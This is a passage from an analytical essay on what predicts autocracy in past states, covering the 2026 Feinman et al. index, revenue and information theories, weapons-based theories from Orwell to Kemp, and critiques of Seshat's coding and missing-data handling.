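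Feinman attributes the contrast to revenue. Maya lords controlled a trade in cacao, jade and obsidian, while Teotihuacan probably relied on labour taxes. The claim about Teotihuacan is uncertain because the city left no written accounts. The evidence for labour taxes is largely that people made craft goods in homes all over the city and that nothing shows the government directing long-distance trade.

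### What went with autocracy

Feinman and colleagues compared the index with one other variable at a time, fitting a straight line to each pair. They report R², the share of the variation in the index that the line accounts for. An R² of 0 means the line predicts scores no better than guessing the average for every polity, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every score exactly.

R² is based on squared errors, so it can make a prediction sound more accurate than it is. The typical error shrinks to √(1 − R²) of its original size. For external financing, R² is 0.537 and √(1 − R²) is 0.68, so knowing how a state was financed reduces the typical error by about a third. The last column of the table gives this reduction for each variable.

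| Variable | Observations | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since farming began | 39 | 0.047 | 2% |
| Population (logarithm) | 40 | 0.112 | 6% |
| Levels of hierarchy | 35 | 0.166 | 9% |
| Inequality in goods and burials | 40 | 0.367 | 20% |
| Appointment of officials by merit or by loyalty | 31 | 0.533 | 32% |
| External financing | 40 | 0.537 | 32% |
| Spectacular rather than participatory ritual | 39 | 0.585 | 36% |

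Larger polities were slightly more autocratic on average, but population is a poor guide to how autocratic any particular polity was. It explained 11 per cent of the variation in the paper, although Feinman told Scientific American that the figure was around a quarter. This weak relationship supports keeping dominance separate from narrower rule. The three world regions did not differ noticeably in how autocratic their polities were. Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) in North America and Monte Albán in southern Mexico all scored as relatively democratic, as did Athens and Republican Rome.

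Feinman and colleagues also suggest that size may raise the potential for autocracy, so that large states can be very autocratic but need not be. The R² of a linear fit cannot test this. If size raised only the upper limit on autocracy, scores would vary more among large polities than among small ones, so a test would have to compare the variation in the two groups.

Some of these polities are also evidence about how long shared power can last. Monte Albán's government stayed relatively collective for more than a thousand years, longer than most dynasties last, though monuments to hereditary rulers appeared before the city's collapse. A study of persistence limited to autocracies would miss such cases.

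### Problems with the 2026 study

There are only forty observations, and they are not independent. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for R² would run from about 0 to 0.34 for population and from 0.30 to 0.72 for external financing. External financing would then almost certainly be a better predictor than population, but it would be unclear whether it was better than ritual or the appointment of officials. The real uncertainty is greater because seven of the observations are of Rome in different periods, and each period resembles the next.

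The sample also depends on who took part, because the researchers scored societies they already knew. The organizers chose most of these researchers through a competitive application. The sample includes no African polities, although Blanton and Fargher had found ten well-documented states south of the Sahara. A random sample would be impossible because most past societies left too little evidence, but the choice of cases may have favoured places that archaeologists find interesting because they lacked kings.

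The same expert usually scored both a society's government and its finances. In Penn State's *Q&A*, Jacob Holland-Lulewicz, a team member, says that everyone on the paper had worked on autocracy and democracy before. Many of them probably knew the revenue theory, and someone who expects a ruler with trade wealth to be an autocrat may interpret ambiguous ruins as evidence of autocracy. Feinman and a colleague reviewed the scores for consistency, and the whole team discussed them at a second workshop. These checks help the team apply the rules consistently, but they cannot remove an expectation that everyone shares. Having people who did not know the theory score the societies might remove it.

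Some of the measures overlap. One large palace can determine up to four of the six answers in the first group, because the proxies include whether there was a palace, how much larger it was than an average house, whether it was more than five times larger, and whether leaders made decisions there. Averaging within groups reduces the effect of this overlap, but the index also overlaps with the variables that the team compares it with. The ritual score covers whether the ruler was the central figure and whether he claimed to be a god, while the index covers whether monuments and inscriptions glorified him, so a strong association between the two is unsurprising.

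Ritual has a higher R² than financing, and the appointment of officials has almost the same R² as financing. Yet the paper calls financing the strongest indicator of autocracy in its headline result, and Human Bridges' *Vicious Cycles* calls it the strongest "by far". A better reason to emphasize financing is that it is a more plausible cause than ritual and overlaps less with the index. It still overlaps somewhat, because two of the four questions about external revenue ask whether a ruler controlled mines or trade routes, and a ruler who controls these already has a good deal of power.

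Those four questions also measure how many kinds of external revenue a state had, not how much it received. A state that got all its income from one rich mine scores 0.25, while a state with a little income from each of four sources scores 1. Internal revenue alone had a less robust association with the index, because every polity in the sample had some. The evidence that independent income goes with autocracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that taxation goes with shared power, which matches the asymmetry among Blanton and Fargher's 30 states.

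Finally, the regressions do not show whether external revenue or autocracy came first. External revenue may make a ruler less dependent on his people, or a ruler who already doesn't depend on them may seize sources of revenue such as mines. Feinman describes the second process, in which autocrats who can capture farm labour turn taxpaying farms into estates worked by people without rights, converting internal revenue into external revenue. *Vicious Cycles* describes concentrated power, inequality and independent revenue as reinforcing one another. That is plausible, but in such a feedback loop a high R² cannot show how much autocracy a new source of revenue would cause. The seven Roman periods could at least show whether financing changed before power became more concentrated, but the published regressions pool them with the other polities.

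### What rulers need to know

Stasavage also attributes shared rule to council members knowing what their districts produced when rulers did not. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested this explanation using geography, which has an advantage over revenue as a predictor because a council cannot change the fertility of the surrounding land.

They reasoned that where the land is uniform, a ruler can estimate one village's harvest from the next village's, but where it varies, he has to ask the villagers. For each society in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, they calculated how much the potential crop yield varied across nine neighbouring squares of land, each about nine kilometres across at the equator.

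About 60 per cent of the societies had a council, in the local community or at the centre. Councils were more common on varied land. After allowing for region and other geography, the main estimate implies that doubling the variation raised the chance of a council by about 4 percentage points, and a tenfold increase raised it by about 15. This effect is modest, and it was no longer statistically significant when Ahmed and Stasavage compared only societies with the same principal crop. That comparison used 128 societies instead of 158, and the estimate fell only from 0.064 to 0.052, so the smaller sample may explain part of the loss of significance.

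Ahmed and Stasavage also found signs that a bureaucracy could replace a council. If so, dependence on taxes protects people only while the ruler needs their help to assess what they owe. An improvement in the state's ability to gather information could therefore concentrate power even if revenue still came from ordinary farmers.

But the 2026 study, of which Stasavage is also an author, found that officials appointed on merit went with more collective government. Feinman's explanation is that a state that taxes many people needs competent staff, who can restrain a ruler. He gives the example of Chinese officials, who had to pass examinations and often had interests of their own. The two studies measure different things. Ahmed and Stasavage recorded whether a society had full-time officials unrelated to the ruler, while Feinman and colleagues scored how officials obtained and kept their posts.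 Officials may weaken councils but become a new check on the ruler themselves. Ming China fits this pattern, with a large bureaucracy and a score of 14.5 for control over the ruler, one of the highest among the 30 states.

The *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* states that the information theory's mechanism "does not imply any lock-in or long term persistence", so the theory does not predict that any of these arrangements will be permanent. On this view, a ruler who gained power from better information would keep that power only while the advantage lasted.

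### The missing test of weapons

Neither the 27 proxies nor the variables in the 2026 regressions measure weapons or armies, so the study cannot rule out an effect of military capability on how many people rule. *Vicious Cycles* says that technological development is not among the strongest predictors of autocracy, but the only technology in the published regressions is farming, represented by the time since it began.

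Military capability might affect who rules by bringing in revenue. Julius Caesar's conquest of Gaul made him rich, and he used that wealth against the institutions of the Roman Republic. Feinman and colleagues include plunder in their definition of external revenue, though none of their four questions covers it. If weapons bring a ruler plunder and plunder makes him less dependent on taxpayers, the revenue theory explains how a capability jump narrows rule and doesn't compete with that claim. A regression that included both weapons and revenue would then understate the effect of weapons, because it would attribute to revenue the part of that effect that passes through revenue.

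*The Origins of Political Institutions* relates geography to inclusive government and reports that its results hold after considering the severity of conflicts. This is the closest this literature comes to a military control. But severe wars can occur with any kind of weapon, so the control does not settle whether theories about who can own the weapons are right, because those theories make more specific predictions.

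Researchers already have data for a more direct test. The political scientist Marc Ross coded 90 societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and found that 12 of his variables formed a scale, which he called "concentration of political power". The variables include checks on leaders, the removal of unpopular leaders and how many adults took part in community decisions. *Pathogens and Politics* compares this scale with the historical prevalence of infectious disease, and researchers could compare it with weapons in the same way. But the scale also counts police, tax collectors and the level of taxation, so a society could score higher because it had a stronger state, even if no fewer people controlled that state.

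Seshat has codes for formal limits on rulers, such as whether other institutions could constrain a ruler and whether there was a legal way to remove one. In 2018 Mullins and colleagues used these codes to study the Axial Age, a supposed turning point between about 800 and 200 BCE when several Eurasian societies began to hold rulers to universal moral standards. They found that many of the traits associated with it had appeared hundreds or thousands of years earlier. Their study compared when and where the traits appeared. Neither it nor the Seshat studies of 2021 and 2022 tested whether military technology predicted them.

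Such a test would compare polities that acquired iron and cavalry with similar polities that did not, to see whether the first group was more likely to lose these limits over the following centuries. It would be the most direct test of narrower rule that Seshat allows, but it would detect only formal changes. Augustus, for example, kept the Senate and the annual magistrates after he took control of Rome.

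## The view that it depends on who can own the weapons

People with weapons can bargain with a ruler by threatening to fight, much as taxpayers can by withholding money. According to an old theory, a new weapon therefore concentrates power within a polity if it is expensive or scarce, and spreads power if most people can get one. If the theory is right, a capability jump leads to rule by fewer people only when few people can obtain the capability.

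### Orwell's rule

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell proposed that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people "have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. The flintlock musket worked fairly well and people could make it almost anywhere, which he thought made the American and French revolutions possible.

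Orwell thought that only three or four countries could afford to make atomic bombs. He expected two or three super-states, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy, to divide the world, and he expected their subjects to lose all power to revolt. He therefore predicted that power would become concentrated both in a few polities and within each of them.

Two superpowers did dominate the next four decades without fighting each other directly. But most colonies became independent, North Vietnam outlasted the United States in a long war, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its nuclear arsenal intact. Governments can use atomic bombs to deter other states, but not to patrol streets or collect taxes. Orwell's rule depends on which weapon is dominant, and the weapon that decides wars between states may differ from the one that keeps a population under control.

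Gunpowder is also a difficult case for this view. One reply to the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* notes that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and objects that democracy did not follow. The same technology can produce both cheap and expensive weapons, and part of the explanation may be that gunpowder also brought siege cannon, which few lords could afford. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, summarizes the historian Charles Tilly's argument that artillery and gunpowder pushed European states to extract more resources and centralize their administration.

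### How many people have to fight

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski was more interested in how many people an army needed. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), as quoted in the blog post *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argued that military organization shapes a society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence". His measure, the military participation ratio, is roughly the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. When the ratio is low, a small armed class can keep more for itself, but as it rises, rulers depend on more people and should have to treat them better.

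In *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011) model how expensive weapons could have this effect. Their model has two hereditary classes, warriors and peasants, and each grows or shrinks until its income just covers the cost of replacing itself. Warriors need a higher income because they have to equip and train their children for war.

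Suppose a peasant needs 1 unit of food and a warrior needs 3, and the warriors take 30 units of a harvest of 120. The land then supports 10 warriors and 90 peasants. If more expensive weapons raise a warrior's needs to 6 units and the harvest stays the same, those 30 units support only 5 warriors, each with twice the income, and the gap between the classes widens. If the warriors had instead kept their cheap weapons and seized 60 units, their numbers would have grown to 20, but in the long run none of them would have been richer. Rowthorn and colleagues say that the effect of more expensive weapons agrees with the cases Andreski collected. But the model is about income, and it assumes that only the warriors carry arms.

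Orwell's rule and Andreski's ratio usually give the same prediction, because armies with expensive weapons tend to be small. They give different predictions for the trireme, the warship on which Athens built its naval empire. The trireme was one of the most expensive weapons of its time, and rich citizens paid much of its running costs, so Orwell's rule predicts rule by the few. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens, so Andreski's ratio predicts that power will be shared more widely. Athens was a democracy, which supports Andreski's ratio, though it is only one case.

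### Kemp's monopolizable weapons

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, made weapons part of a broader theory in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. He argues that three "fuels" produce such societies.

- Lootable resources are goods that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain.
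- Monopolizable weapons are those that a small group can keep to itself, such as bronze ones, which required scarce metals and expertise.
- Caged land is territory that people cannot easily leave, such as the Nile valley with desert on both sides.

Kemp treats grain as a source of domination, whereas according to the revenue theory, a ruler who taxes farmers has to bargain with them. Both could be right if farmers can bargain only where they can leave or fight back.

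In *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, Wismayer calls Seshat a central pillar of Kemp's research. Kemp's figures for how long states last come from his own dataset, Mortality of States, which covers 300 states over five thousand years. He says that dominance hierarchies were common to the states he studied. But the evidence Wismayer reports for the three fuels consists of case studies, including Bronze Age chiefdoms, Rome, Han China and the European colonial empires. Kemp's claim that inequality rose before societies collapsed likewise rests on individual sites, such as Çatalhöyük in Turkey and Teotihuacan. Seshat can show that a polity used bronze weapons, but not that a few people monopolized them.

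Kemp applies the same three fuels to the present. Data is now a lootable resource, autonomous drones and nuclear warheads are monopolizable weapons, and borders and mass surveillance are the cage. He warns of a "Silicon Goliath", in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy. In a passage that Kilian (2025) quotes in *The Cost of Greatness*, he adds that companies use the captured data to automate thinking. According to Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), his remedies include halting production of dangerous technologies and weapons by returning them to democratic control.

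This argument relies on an analogy that is loose in places. A farmer whose grain is stolen goes hungry, but a person whose data is copied still has it. Drones can't always be monopolized either, since small ones are cheap. Another reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that the future depends on whether the dominant force is a young engineer with a drone or an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model. In the essay itself, as in Davidson and colleagues' work, the greater concern is how obedient robot soldiers would be. Cheap drones that needed no operators would spread power by Orwell's rule, since anyone could own one, but concentrate it by Andreski's, since rulers would need fewer people to fight.

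A third commenter doubts that robots could secure a territory against a hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. If that is right, rulers would still need some consent, no matter how few soldiers they employed.

### Railways and mass armies

The best quantitative evidence concerns military participation. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their 443 observations each cover one country in one year of war and record the army's size and its share of the population, a measure similar to Andreski's ratio.

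They first looked for changes after three dates, comparing each country with itself. The table gives the estimates from the working-paper version.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Change in army size | Change in share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution and the "nation in arms" | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | First major use of railways in war | +2.0 million | +2.1 percentage points |
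| 1970 | Effective cruise missiles | −1.2 million | −2.0 percentage points |

Before railways, an army had to live largely off the surrounding land, and a force of millions would soon have starved. Revolutionary France's army reached 732,000 soldiers in 1794, or 2.7 per cent of the population. In the First World War, France mobilized more than five million, over 15 per cent.

Onorato and colleagues then added the length of each country's railways to the model. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. The jump after 1859 shrank to about 220,000 soldiers and was no longer statistically significant, as expected if railways explain most of the jump.

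States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would produce the same association. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war tended to take control of existing railways and, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. They also compared Britain's army and navy, because railways can supply soldiers but not ships at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. The evidence on cruise missiles is much weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the association disappears when the two world wars are left out.

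The study shows that technology can either increase or decrease the number of people a state needs to fight. It also counts against focusing only on cost, because railways are extremely expensive yet widened participation. But it does not test whether participation gave people power, because democracy is one of its predictors, not an outcome. Democracies at war put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population into military service, but this may be because citizens who already have rights are more willing to serve.

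Levy describes a bargain that could connect military service to political power, in which the state grants rights in return for sacrifice. Women in several countries gained the vote after major wars, and the United States lowered its voting age during the Vietnam War. Levy proposes hypotheses but does not test them, and notes that many autocracies reward soldiers directly instead of extending rights. The connection can be weak, as in Russia, which introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

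### The hard case of iron

Bronze requires copper and tin, which rarely occur together, so whoever controlled the trade in these metals could control the weapons. Iron ore is common, and the archaeologist Gordon Childe argued in *What Happened in History* (1942) that cheap iron democratized farming, industry and war, because a commoner with iron weapons could face a Bronze Age noble on more equal terms. Similarly, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, chariots required so much scarce metal and skill that only a small aristocracy ever owned them, until plentiful iron returned military power to peasants and townspeople from about 1000 BCE.

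Yet Seshat's score for iron and cavalry strongly predicts larger polities. This seems to contradict Childe only if a larger state must have fewer rulers. Suppose ten neighbouring polities each have 10,000 people, with 100 charioteers making the decisions. The farmers of one polity acquire iron weapons, and that polity admits 2,000 of them to a ruling assembly, then conquers the other nine. Power is now more concentrated among polities, because one has replaced ten, but less concentrated within the victorious polity, where 2,000 people make the decisions instead of 100.

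The result also depends on who is counted. If the assembly had only 500 members, the number of decision-makers in the winning polity would still have risen fivefold, but their share of its population would have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent because the conquered people would have no vote.

Andreski's theory allows for both outcomes because he gave them different causes. He linked inequality within a society to the participation ratio. He linked the size of political units to the balance between attack and defence, with larger units forming when attack was strong. Iron could have armed more people and also made conquest easier.

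Rome fit this combination for several centuries. Its early soldiers bought their own equipment, and one of its main voting assemblies grouped citizens by wealth into classes that reflected the equipment they could afford. The rich had more votes, but ordinary infantrymen had some. The republic conquered most of the Mediterranean before it became a monarchy. Andreski feared a similar sequence in his own time, and doubted that the United States would remain liberal and democratic if it came to rule the world.

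Assyria is a counterexample to Childe, since it built an iron-using empire under a powerful king. Excavators of Sargon II's palace at Khorsabad found a store of about 160 tonnes of iron. According to Kilian, Kemp himself lists iron after bronze among the weapons that can be monopolized. A ruler who cannot control iron ore may still control the smiths, the arsenals and the right to carry a sword.

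Seshat's combined score also cannot show whether the theory is right. Under the theory, cheap iron should spread power and expensive warhorses should concentrate it, so a study that used the score to predict who ruled might find no effect because the two had cancelled out. The cost of a horse also varied, from a heavy expense for a Chinese farmer to ordinary property for a herder on the steppe.

### What a direct test would need

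MilTech records only whether a polity used a weapon, not what it cost or who held it. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying Japan, ordered that farmers' swords, spears and guns be confiscated. This changed who could fight without changing the technology, so MilTech would stay the same. A direct test would need the following variables for each polity and date.

| Variable | What to record |
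|---|---|
| Cost | Days of labour, or head of cattle, needed to equip one soldier |
| Possession | Whether soldiers, local lords or the ruler supplied the weapons and kept them in peacetime |
| Legal access | Which groups could own weapons |
| Participation | Share of adults who fought or trained |
| Effectiveness | Whether people with the weapon could defeat the ruler's own troops |
| Concentration within the polity | The autocracy index, or Seshat's codes for formal limits on rulers |
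| Revenue | Income that the ruler alone controlled |

Some evidence of weapon costs exists. An early medieval law code of the Ripuarian Franks valued a lance and shield at 2 gold coins, about the price of an ox. A horse, mail coat, helmet, leg armour and sword were valued at 43 gold coins in total. Costs will be much harder to find for societies without written records, though weapons found in graves may show how many people owned them.

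*Warfare* (2015), a chapter of the political scientist Carles Boix's *Political Order and Inequality*, studies the political effects of weapons through the materials used to make them. Boix argues that monarchies became more common as military technology favoured looters over producers. He also warns that weapons are hard to separate from army organization, since an army that adopts horses tends to reorganize into fast units. Researchers would therefore learn most from cases where the cost of weapons and the level of military participation predict opposite political effects, such as triremes and railways.

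Testing the theory would also require knowing the order of events. Hideyoshi could disarm the farmers because he had already defeated most of his rivals, so in Japan concentrated power determined who owned the weapons. To support the theory, a study would have to find that the cost or availability of weapons changed before the number of people with a say in decisions did.

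## Whether the codes can be trusted

Any claim about which of two changes came first depends on the dates in the database. Seshat's best-known failure involved such a claim. In 2019 a group including several of its founders reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown very large. The group retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that most of the codes for this belief were "unknown" and that the analysis had counted these unknowns as "absent".

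### Gods and large societies

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François et al., 2019) tested the "big gods" hypothesis. The hypothesis is that strangers cooperate more readily if they believe a god, or a process such as karma, will punish cheats, and that this belief helped small societies grow into large ones. If so, social complexity should rise faster after moralizing gods appear than before.

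The team coded 414 polities in 30 areas and condensed 51 variables into one social complexity score from 0 to 1. It counted moralizing gods as present if there was evidence of a high god who enforced morality, or of supernatural punishment for unfairness, failing to return favours or disloyalty to the group. Twelve areas had complexity scores from both before and after the first recorded belief in moralizing gods.

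In those areas, complexity rose more than five times as fast before moralizing gods appeared as after. In 10 of the 12, the gods appeared within a century of the complexity score passing 0.6, which corresponds to a population of roughly a million. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods may have helped hold large empires together but were not needed to build them.

Small societies may have believed in moralizing gods without anyone writing it down. Whitehouse and colleagues replied that writing came before the first recorded moralizing gods in nine of the 12 areas, by 400 years on average. But early writing, such as the administrative texts from Uruk, may not mention beliefs. In the Kachi Plain, in Pakistan, Seshat records writing in 2500 BCE, but scholars have never deciphered the script of that period. Writing then disappears from the area's codes until 300 BCE, when moralizing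 gods also first appear.

### Counting unknown as absent

*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the team's data and computer code. Of the 801 observations of belief, 490 (61 per cent) were "unknown" or "suspected unknown", mostly in societies of fewer than a million people. The code changed all 490 to "absent", which the team's paper did not mention. In 11 of the 12 areas, every observation from the thousand years before moralizing gods first appeared was unknown. Only the Middle Yellow River Valley in China had a known absence.

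This can reverse the order of events. Suppose six societies each grew from small to large, and all six held the belief afterwards.

| Society | Belief before growth | Order from known codes | Order if unknown means absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | belief first | belief first |
| B | present | belief first | belief first |
| C | absent | growth first | growth first |
| D | unknown | cannot tell | growth first |
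| E | unknown | cannot tell | growth first |
| F | unknown | cannot tell | growth first |

Belief came first in two of the three societies with known codes. After the recoding, growth came first in four of the six societies. Belief could actually have come first in anywhere from two to five, so the evidence does not establish the order.

Leaving out the unknowns can also mislead. Societies A and B may have known codes only because literate visitors described their beliefs, while coders can rarely establish that a society without writing lacked a belief. In the real data, this problem was extreme. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between missing data and "absent" after the recoding. For two yes-or-no variables, that implies only about a dozen known absences among the 801 observations, compared with about 300 known presences. Any method that learns from the known values will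 therefore predict that nearly every society believed in moralizing gods.

When the critics removed the unknowns or used standard methods to fill them in, moralizing gods became probable in much smaller societies. Their model estimated that such gods emerged, on average, about 960 years before they were first recorded. The original conclusion therefore depended on the recoding, but a dozen known absences are too few to establish the opposite.

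### A dispute over one century

Beheim and colleagues also tried moving the first appearance of moralizing gods back by a century. With the original date, complexity rose faster in the 700 years before the gods appeared than in the 700 years after, with a t value of −4.87. The t value is the difference in growth rates divided by its standard error, and it is negative when growth was faster before the gods. With the earlier date, it was +3.44, which reversed the finding to faster growth after the gods appeared.

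One century made so much difference because of conquest. Seshat codes whole polities, so the population recorded for an area can jump from a few thousand to about 20 million when an empire absorbs it. This happened in three of the 12 areas. The conquerors also brought a well-documented religion, so the belief and the larger population first appeared in the data together, and the test counted the jump in population as growth that came before belief in the gods.

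Patrick Savage, one of the paper's authors, replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019) that the one-century move makes no sense in six of the areas. In Pakistan, for example, it would place Zoroastrianism a hundred years before the Achaemenid Empire brought it there. In the other six areas, moving the date by 100 years did not reverse the order in any of them, moving it by 300 years reversed the order in two, and moving it by 500 years reversed it in three.

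Savage is right about when those particular religions arrived. But the local people may have had earlier moralizing beliefs that nobody recorded, so the arrival of a literate empire doesn't date the first such belief. When Beheim and colleagues pooled the six areas without conquest or missionaries, they found no significant difference between growth before and after the date assigned to moralizing gods (t = −1.34). With that date moved by 300 years, growth was again faster afterwards (t = 2.71).

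The same problem affects tests of claims about weapons. An empire that conquers an area may bring cavalry and a very large population in the same century, and the codes for that area cannot show which came first where the empire began.

### The retraction and the second attempt

The authors retracted the paper in July 2021 and submitted new analyses. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), Whitehouse, François and colleagues corrected their treatment of missing data, expanded the codebook and used a more direct statistical test of causation. They again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods, and that belief in these gods did not contribute to those increases. A companion article, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), attributed both complexity and moralizing religion mainly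 to war, supported by resources such as productive farming.

In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin and colleagues replied to other scholars' commentaries on the companion article. They wrote that most commentators broadly accepted its conclusions, while some wanted other measures tried before anyone rejected the hypothesis for good. Turchin and colleagues thought other measures were unlikely to change the result, because these would be closely related to the ones they had used.

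The second attempt addresses the complaint about recoding, but largely the same people chose the variables, supervised the coding and ran the new tests. Finding the same result in a separately coded database would be stronger evidence. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos see the episode more as a demonstration of how much the field's results depend on decisions about coding and missing data than as an indictment of the field.

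### What the historians objected to

Historians and archaeologists had meanwhile examined the codes themselves. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) accused the Seshat team of relying on research assistants who lacked the training to judge the sources.

Their first complaint was that specialists had seen too little of the data. Whitehouse and colleagues had written that coding religion and ritual needed experts at every step. But when the paper came out, the website credited a named expert with checking both sets of variables for 13 per cent of polities and one set for 24 per cent. For the other 63 per cent, it credited no named expert with checking either set. The expert it named most often, for 49 polities from Mongolia to Cambodia, told the critics that she had taken no part in coding or checking. The Seshat team said the online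 credits had been inaccurate and revised them.

The sources were often thin or irrelevant. To code religion in Mongolia under the Qing dynasty, an assistant used a short introduction to Buddhism that describes monks collecting food on daily rounds, which monks in Qing China did not do. The source for Angkor, in Cambodia, was a general introduction to Hinduism, and the quoted passage was about India some 1,500 years earlier.

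Assistants also copied codes from one period to the next. For the Middle Yellow River Valley, 110 codes on religion and ritual rested on 16 separate observations, so a count of codes would overstate the evidence almost sevenfold. Assistants used an expert's remark about rituals every 60 days under the Shang dynasty to code every later polity up to the Ming, a span of almost 3,000 years. Copying can hide changes that took place between observations, making a society look more stable than it was.

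Finally, some of the categories fit the history badly. A single value for a period of 100 to 300 years hides gradual change. The early periods for Latium follow traditional dates such as the death of Romulus, who may never have existed. Every entry on religion for Latium from 312 to 1527 CE is identical, although Christianity changed over those 1,200 years.

"Unknown" sometimes meant that nobody had looked. The coders marked supernatural punishment as unknown in China for more than a thousand years after 1122 BCE, based on one remark by a specialist in a much later period. Yet treatises on the subject survive from those centuries, including parts of the *Mozi*. The one known absence in the 12 areas is also doubtful, because it rests on one scholar's view of the late Shang, and two other experts on the period disagree with him.

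Slingerland and several co-authors help run the Database of Religious History, a competing project in which experts write the entries. When they compared the two databases on 12 early Chinese polities, the codes for religion and ritual agreed in less than a third of cases. That result is alarming, but the comparison covers only one region and a subject unusually hard to code, and it assumes that their own experts are right.

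### Replies and changes of procedure

Whitehouse and colleagues had tried having an expert enter and approve every code, but found this too slow. They preferred to check the codes in several rounds and publish the sources openly, so that anyone could find mistakes. Savage added that none of the analyses had used the copied ritual codes from China. Changing the disputed Shang code made no difference, because the late Shang was already almost as complex as the dynasty that followed it.

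This answers the objections about those particular codes. But correcting codes one at a time cannot reveal an error like the recoding, which affected hundreds of codes in the same direction.

Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues answered three further critiques in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward* (2024). They said the critics had misread the 2019 paper as evidence that moralizing gods played a decisive role, when it had tested that idea and found it unsupported. They also denied that their methods reduced religion or social complexity in the ways the critics claimed.

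The team has since made its data easier to check. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) published about 36,000 Seshat codes in a machine-readable form that links each one to its source and shows whether experts have reviewed it. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of them. From past experience, the team expects reviewing the other 22,000 to change fewer than 5 per cent. Most of the sources are still in English, which probably makes coverage worse for regions with large literatures in other languages.

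The team reviewed the codes its articles needed, and those articles have concentrated on social complexity and warfare, so the codes behind the dominance claim are among the best checked. Weapons are also easier to code than beliefs, since a sword in a grave needs less interpretation than a hymn. Codes for limits on rulers are more like codes for beliefs, because a coder has to know the scholarship on a society to decide whether a council could really restrain its king.

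### Filling gaps by multiple imputation

Seshat's researchers usually deal with gaps by multiple imputation, which works as follows.

- A statistical model learns how the variables are related in polities where they are known, such as how population goes with territory.
- For each gap, a computer draws a value at random from the range that the model considers plausible. It does this several times, which produces several complete datasets. The 2019 paper used 20 for its complexity score.
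- The researchers run the analysis on each dataset and average the results.
- They add the disagreement between the datasets to the uncertainty of the final estimate.

With m datasets, the usual formula for the last step is T = W + (1 + 1/m)B, where T is the total variance of the estimate, W is the average variance within each dataset, and B is the variance between the estimates from different datasets. Suppose 20 datasets give estimates that average 0.10 and have a standard deviation of 0.04, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Then T = 0.0009 + 1.05 × 0.0016 = 0.00258, and the new standard error is its square root, 0.051. The adjustment moves the average effect from 3.3 standard errors above zero to just under two, which makes the result borderline.

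Standard imputation works only if the known variables account for why values are missing. If small polities have more gaps, for example, it can fill them using data from other small polities. But it gives biased results if, among otherwise similar polities, those with one form of government leave more evidence than those with another. A king may build a stone palace, while an assembly may meet in a field and leave little trace. If coders have evidence only from the palaces, imputation will overestimate how many of the remaining polities had kings.

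Imputing missing values fails when almost no comparable cases are known, as with belief in small societies. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their imputation of complexity by removing one region at a time and predicting it from the others, and the method did well. But this kind of test can use only known values, so it cannot show how accurate the method is for polities that left no evidence.

Researchers can avoid imputation by using only recorded values, as *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) does with Seshat's social complexity data. This keeps imputed values out of the result but gives more weight to well-documented societies. A useful check is to run the analysis twice, first with every unknown set to "present" and then with every unknown set to "absent". The gaps do not matter if the conclusion holds in both runs, but the 2019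 conclusion would not have.

### Which way the gaps would bias a test

Stone walls, arrowheads and metal blades survive well in the ground, but wooden bows, leather shields and quilted armour usually rot unless the soil is very dry, waterlogged or frozen. Horse bones do not always show whether anyone rode the animal, and the rope or leather tack of early riders rarely lasts. The first evidence of perishable equipment is often a picture or a text, which may date from long after the equipment was first used.

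This affects the finding that megaempires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry, because early riders are easier to miss than large empires. If the first evidence of cavalry in a region dates from a century after cavalry arrived, the real delay was four or five centuries, which makes it even less plausible that a sudden lead quickly produced an empire.

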